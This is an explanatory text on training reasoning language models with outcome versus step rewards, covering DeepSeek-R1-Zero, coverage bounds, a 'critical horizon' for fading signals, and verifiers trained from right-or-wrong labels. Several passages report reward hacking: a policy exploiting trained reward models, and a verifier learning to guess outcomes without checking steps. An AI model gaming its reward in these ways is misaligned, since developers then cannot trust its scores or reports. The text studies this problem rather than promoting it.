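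## When a reward for the final answer is enough

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to solve competition mathematics without any step rewards (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. Developers usually have such a model imitate worked solutions first, but the team skipped that stage and went straight to GRPO.

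The reward for the resulting model, R1-Zero, had two parts with equal weight. One part checked the answer, either by comparing it with the known solution or by running a program against tests. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither part checked whether the reasoning was sound.

### What R1-Zero achieved

Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates took about 5.3 million attempts. Single-try accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer chains, check its own work and try alternative methods, although the reward did not score these habits directly.

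The starting model made this much easier. If it had solved every training question 15.6% of the time, only about 7% of its groups of 16 answers would have contained no right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

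DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a process reward model. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are expensive. And a policy learns to exploit a trained reward model, so the developer has to retrain it. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same last objection to trained outcome reward models.

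The exploits in the previous section support that objection, though Clip and Delta can prevent some of them. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without step rewards, but not how much faster or better the same model would have learned with good ones.

Rewarding only the answer also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it often mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, the team added a small set of readable example solutions and a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

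The approach also needs a reliable way to check results. For general requests, such as writing tasks, the team used trained reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training led to reward hacking. Evaluating each software engineering attempt took so long that the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 improved little on them.

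### How much data a total reward needs

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* compares step and outcome feedback theoretically. It considers a learner with a fixed set of attempts and only the total reward for each.

An exam with 20 independent questions illustrates the result. Each question has one right answer, and the examiner returns only the total mark. The learner has a set of candidate rules for how many marks each answer earns. It picks the rule whose totals best match the observed ones, then treats that rule's marks for each question as if the examiner had given them.

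For a policy π, the error in its predicted average total is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N).

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of attempts in the data, M the number of candidate rules, and C a measure of coverage. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes at most about H³ · C · log(M/δ) / ε² attempts. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of steps multiplies this figure by eight. This growth is polynomial, which is much slower than exponential.

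Coverage measures how well the data represent the policy being evaluated. Each step in each state has a ratio, which is how often that policy takes the step divided by how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios. If the data come from a student who gets each question right 80% of the time, and the policy being evaluated is a perfect student, the perfect student gives each right answer 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as often, so C is 1.25.

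Comparing whole exams instead gives a much larger ratio, 87, because the first student hands in a perfect exam only 1.2% of the time. Many earlier analyses relied on this ratio, which can grow exponentially with the length of the attempt. The theorem shows that the smaller, step-by-step ratio is enough.

Errors in the fitted rule can cancel in every total only if they don't depend on the answers. For example, the rule might always give 0.1 too much for the first question and 0.1 too little for the second. This error is harmless because every student takes both questions, so the totals are still right. If the error depends on the answers, the rule gives some combinations of answers the wrong total, and this will be visible in the data. The proof extends this idea to tasks where attempts follow different routes but pass through the same states.

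The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000, although the true requirement may be much lower. The guarantee also holds only if the true rule is among the candidates. Outcome feedback and step rewards both require good coverage, since a learner can't reliably evaluate steps missing from its data with either one.

### Why coverage is poor for reasoning chains

The exam has good coverage because the examiner returns a total mark. If the student instead gets 1 for a perfect exam and 0 otherwise, the state has to record whether every earlier answer was right. The data rarely include a student who reaches the last question without a mistake, and C rises to 87.

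A reward for the final answer usually works like this second exam. In text, the state also includes everything written so far, so two attempts with different openings never reach the same state. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that, for language models that write token by token, step coverage is essentially the same as whole-attempt coverage.

For a policy that always answers correctly, C is then at least 1 divided by the current success rate. The table uses the earlier model that gets each step right 80% of the time, along with R1-Zero's starting point.

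| Case | Success rate | Smallest possible C |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero on AIME 2024, before training | 15.6% | 6.4 |
| 20 steps at 80% each | 1.2% | 87 |
| 50 steps at 80% each | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| No chance of success | 0% | Infinite |

The earlier calculation required the same numbers of attempts, 87 and 70,000, for a usable gradient estimate. The theorem is consistent with the slow learning on long problems because it guarantees polynomial growth only while C stays moderate, and C itself grows exponentially in these examples.

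### Why changes in success work and levels don't

The same paper explains why the change in success rate is a valid step reward, even when a different policy μ supplies the success rates. If each step earns μ's advantage, the intermediate success rates cancel along the attempt. The average total for a policy π is then

(π's average reward) − (μ's average reward).

The second term is the same for every π, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. This guarantee applies to the sum of the advantages. Learning may not be faster, and errors in the estimated advantages can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

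Rewarding the success rate itself doesn't have this property, as a two-step example adapted from the paper shows. A solver first chooses a demanding or an easy method, then works carefully or carelessly. The demanding method always succeeds with careful work and always fails with careless work. The easy method succeeds two-thirds of the time with careful work and half the time with careless work. The policy μ chooses the demanding method and works carelessly, so it always fails.

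| Method, followed by careful work | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Easy | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

Training on the success rates favours the easy method, because μ would succeed more often after choosing it. This lowers the true success rate from 1 to 2/3. Training on the changes correctly favours the demanding method.

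### A problem where the total hides the clue

A model in reinforcement learning collects new attempts as it improves, so the result for fixed data doesn't apply directly. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that outcome feedback can still work well in this case. If one fixed mixture of states and steps covers every policy the learner might try, it needs only about H times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards.

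They also construct a family of problems where outcome feedback is exponentially worse. The learner has to find a secret direction v in a space with d dimensions. It chooses a direction a from a long list, and the number ⟨a, v⟩ measures how close the guess is, with 1 for an exact match. The list is spread out so that every wrong guess has a closeness of at most 2/3. Each attempt has two steps, with average rewards of

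- first step: (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + b)/3
- second step: (1 − ⟨a, v⟩)/3

The bonus b is 1/3 for the exact match and 0 for every other guess.

The second reward indicates how close the learner's guess is. With step rewards, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of attempts that grows roughly as d². If the learner sees only the total, however, the two closeness terms cancel. The total averages 2/3 for every wrong guess and 7/9 for the right one, so the learner can do little better than try the directions on the list one by one. In 100 dimensions, the list can hold more than 600 million directions.

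This doesn't contradict the positive results, because each guess leads to its own state and a modest amount of data can't cover them all. Step rewards make the problem easy because the learner can work out the simple formula for closeness from a few guesses.

The exact cancellation is artificial, but a right-or-wrong check on a hard problem has a similar effect. Solution B of the pens problem is one mistake away from the right answer, yet it gets the same 0 as nonsense. Informative step rewards are part of the task in Chen and colleagues' construction, but someone has to design them for a reasoning problem, and a misleading step reward could be worse than none.

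Chen and colleagues also show how a learner can get stuck if it fits step rewards to totals while collecting its own data. Suppose the first step always gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for option A or 0.19 for option B. A wrong rule assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. The true rewards and the wrong rule both give a total of 0.39 for B. If the learner adopts the wrong rule, it keeps choosing B and never gets the total for A that would correct the rule.

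The loss here is only 0.01, but more data of the same kind won't remove it. PRIME also fits token rewards to the results of the policy's own attempts. Its random sampling gives some protection because the policy still sometimes tries other options.

### How early mistakes fade from view

A mistake also becomes harder to detect from the final answer when many steps follow it. Suppose a chain is either on track or off track after each step. Each new step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other, because the model makes a new mistake or corrects an old one.

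| Steps still to come | Right answer if on track now | Right answer if off track now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 50 | 50.3% | 49.7% |

With 50 steps to go, the outcome contains almost no information about the mistake. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, turns this into a general limit. Let Δ² measure how different the chain's state is after a good step and after a bad one. Each later step leaves at most a fraction η of that difference, so telling the two cases apart from outcomes k steps later takes at least about

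1 / (ηᵏ Δ²)

attempts. With N attempts, a learner can therefore evaluate steps only up to a "critical horizon" of about ln(NΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps before the end.

In the example above, η is (1 − 2 · 0.05)² = 0.81. With a million attempts and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is 55 steps. Emadi's examples also use a million attempts and give horizons of about 32 steps for η = 0.7 and 110 for η = 0.9. Doubling the number of attempts extends the horizon by only 6.6 steps when η is 0.9.

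The analysis also suggests that not every step needs a reward. A check partway through a chain shortens the distance over which the signal fades. For a 200-step chain with a horizon of 55, three evenly spaced checks keep every step within 50 steps of the next check or the final answer. In a simulated 20-step process with three checks, even spacing gave a 40–47% lower worst-case error than other schedules.

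Emadi concludes that step-level feedback is necessary beyond the horizon. That is true for finding out whether an early step was good, but less clear if the aim is only to get right answers, because the signal fades for the same reason the step stops mattering. In the 50-step case, correcting the mistake would raise the success rate by only about half a percentage point.

Such a step may still matter to a better policy. If the chance of switching falls from 5% to 1%, a step 50 places from the end changes the success rate by 36 percentage points instead of 0.5, and the horizon grows from 55 steps to about 285. As a model becomes more reliable, its early steps matter more and the outcome provides more information about them.

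Emadi also argues that sampling many completions from one point helps little, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, even an unlimited number of completions is equivalent to only 1/ρ independent ones. In tests on GSM8K, ρ was about 0.49, so the limit was about two independent completions.

This limit matters when the completions share a quirk that wouldn't appear in other problems. It doesn't apply to measuring the success rate from one partial solution, as VinePPO does, because separately sampled completions are independent once that text is fixed. Their average therefore keeps getting more accurate as more are sampled.

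The evidence for the horizon comes from simulated chains, where the measured decay matched the formula almost exactly. The tests with language models used grade-school problems and covered correlation and the scoring of "mostly correct" solutions. They did not measure how quickly the signal fades in the long chains of a modern reasoning model, so developers can't yet use the formula to work out how long a particular model's chains can get before a reward for the final answer is no longer enough.

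### Learning to find errors from right-or-wrong labels

An outcome reward can also teach a model to judge individual steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, train a verifier as follows:

1. The verifier reads a problem and a finished solution.
2. It writes out its reasoning about the solution.
3. It labels each step valid or invalid, then predicts whether the solution as a whole is right.
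4. It earns 1 if the last prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the verifier wrote, including the step labels.

The verifier gets no labels showing which steps are wrong. But checking the steps carefully makes it more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so training reinforces careful checking. The table shows average F1 scores on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first error.

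| Model | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, new method | 3,200 right-or-wrong labels | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, new method | 3,200 right-or-wrong labels | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, implicit token rewards | 3,200 right-or-wrong labels | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, implicit token rewards | 197,000 right-or-wrong labels | 41.5% |
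| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a stronger model's labels | 78.3% |

With 3,200 labelled solutions, one method reached 77.7% and the other 26.7%. What a model learns from outcome labels therefore depends heavily on how it uses them. The successful verifier also started from a model that could already find many errors when it reasoned in writing. Training raised the F1 score by 13.9 points with written reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when Fan and colleagues removed it.

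They support the method with a bound on how much the verifier's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R).

H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome D is before the verifier starts reasoning, and h(e) is the uncertainty that comes from the verifier's error rate e. H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain D would still be if the verifier knew the true label Y of every step. Suppose these three values are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (for an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

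The bound doesn't prove that the verifier can locate an error. The outcome is either right or wrong, so the bound can never exceed 1 bit, and knowing only that there is a mistake somewhere may be enough to satisfy it. Picking out one of eight steps takes 3 bits. The evidence that the verifier finds the right step comes from ProcessBench.

The formula does help explain when the method should fail. Fan and colleagues list four conditions:

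- **Shortcuts.** The verifier can guess the outcome without checking the steps, for example because wrong solutions look different.
- **Failed training.** The verifier doesn't get better at predicting outcomes.
- **A loose link between steps and outcome.** Valid steps can still lead to failure, or invalid ones to success.
- **A weak starting model.** The model can't reason reliably about individual steps.

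Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it learned to recognise wrong solutions without checking them fully. A version of the model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and stayed stable. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the verifier's responses start getting shorter. This method requires no step labels.

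The quality of the steps is less closely tied to the outcome when a model acts as an agent with tools. An agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it never ran a necessary search. On a test of finding the first error in such tasks, training raised three models' average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but the best of them reached only 49.1%.

Better error detection also did little to improve answer selection. Training the Qwen3-4B-Thinking verifier raised average accuracy from 72.8% to 73.3% when it picked one of eight solutions. These tests use finished solutions, so they don't show whether the step labels would make good rewards for training a solver, which might learn to exploit them.

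### What the data contain and what training uses

A theorem about how much data a learner needs doesn't predict how fast a particular algorithm will learn. The learner in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* fits one rule to all the attempts in its collection. GRPO works with one small group of solutions at a time and gives every part of a solution the same score, so it can miss information that a better method would find. Fu and colleagues' signal-to-noise theorem describes these noisy updates, so it is compatible with the more optimistic result.

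The exam comparison also explains why partial credit helped so much in their experiments, even when every token shared one score. You can tell from a total mark how many answers were right, but not from a mark that only records whether the exam was perfect.

No algorithm can get this information from outcomes if every attempt fails, because every reward is then zero. Training can still progress if step rewards, easier problems or the opening of a known solution raise the success rate first. Suppose one of these raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 90%. The success rate on a 20-step problem then rises from 1.2% to 12%, and the smallest possible C falls from 87 to about 8. At that point, nearly two-thirds of groups of eight contain a right answer, and training can continue with the outcome reward alone. The warm-up experiment on programming puzzles followed this pattern,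 using partial credit first and a pass/fail reward afterwards.
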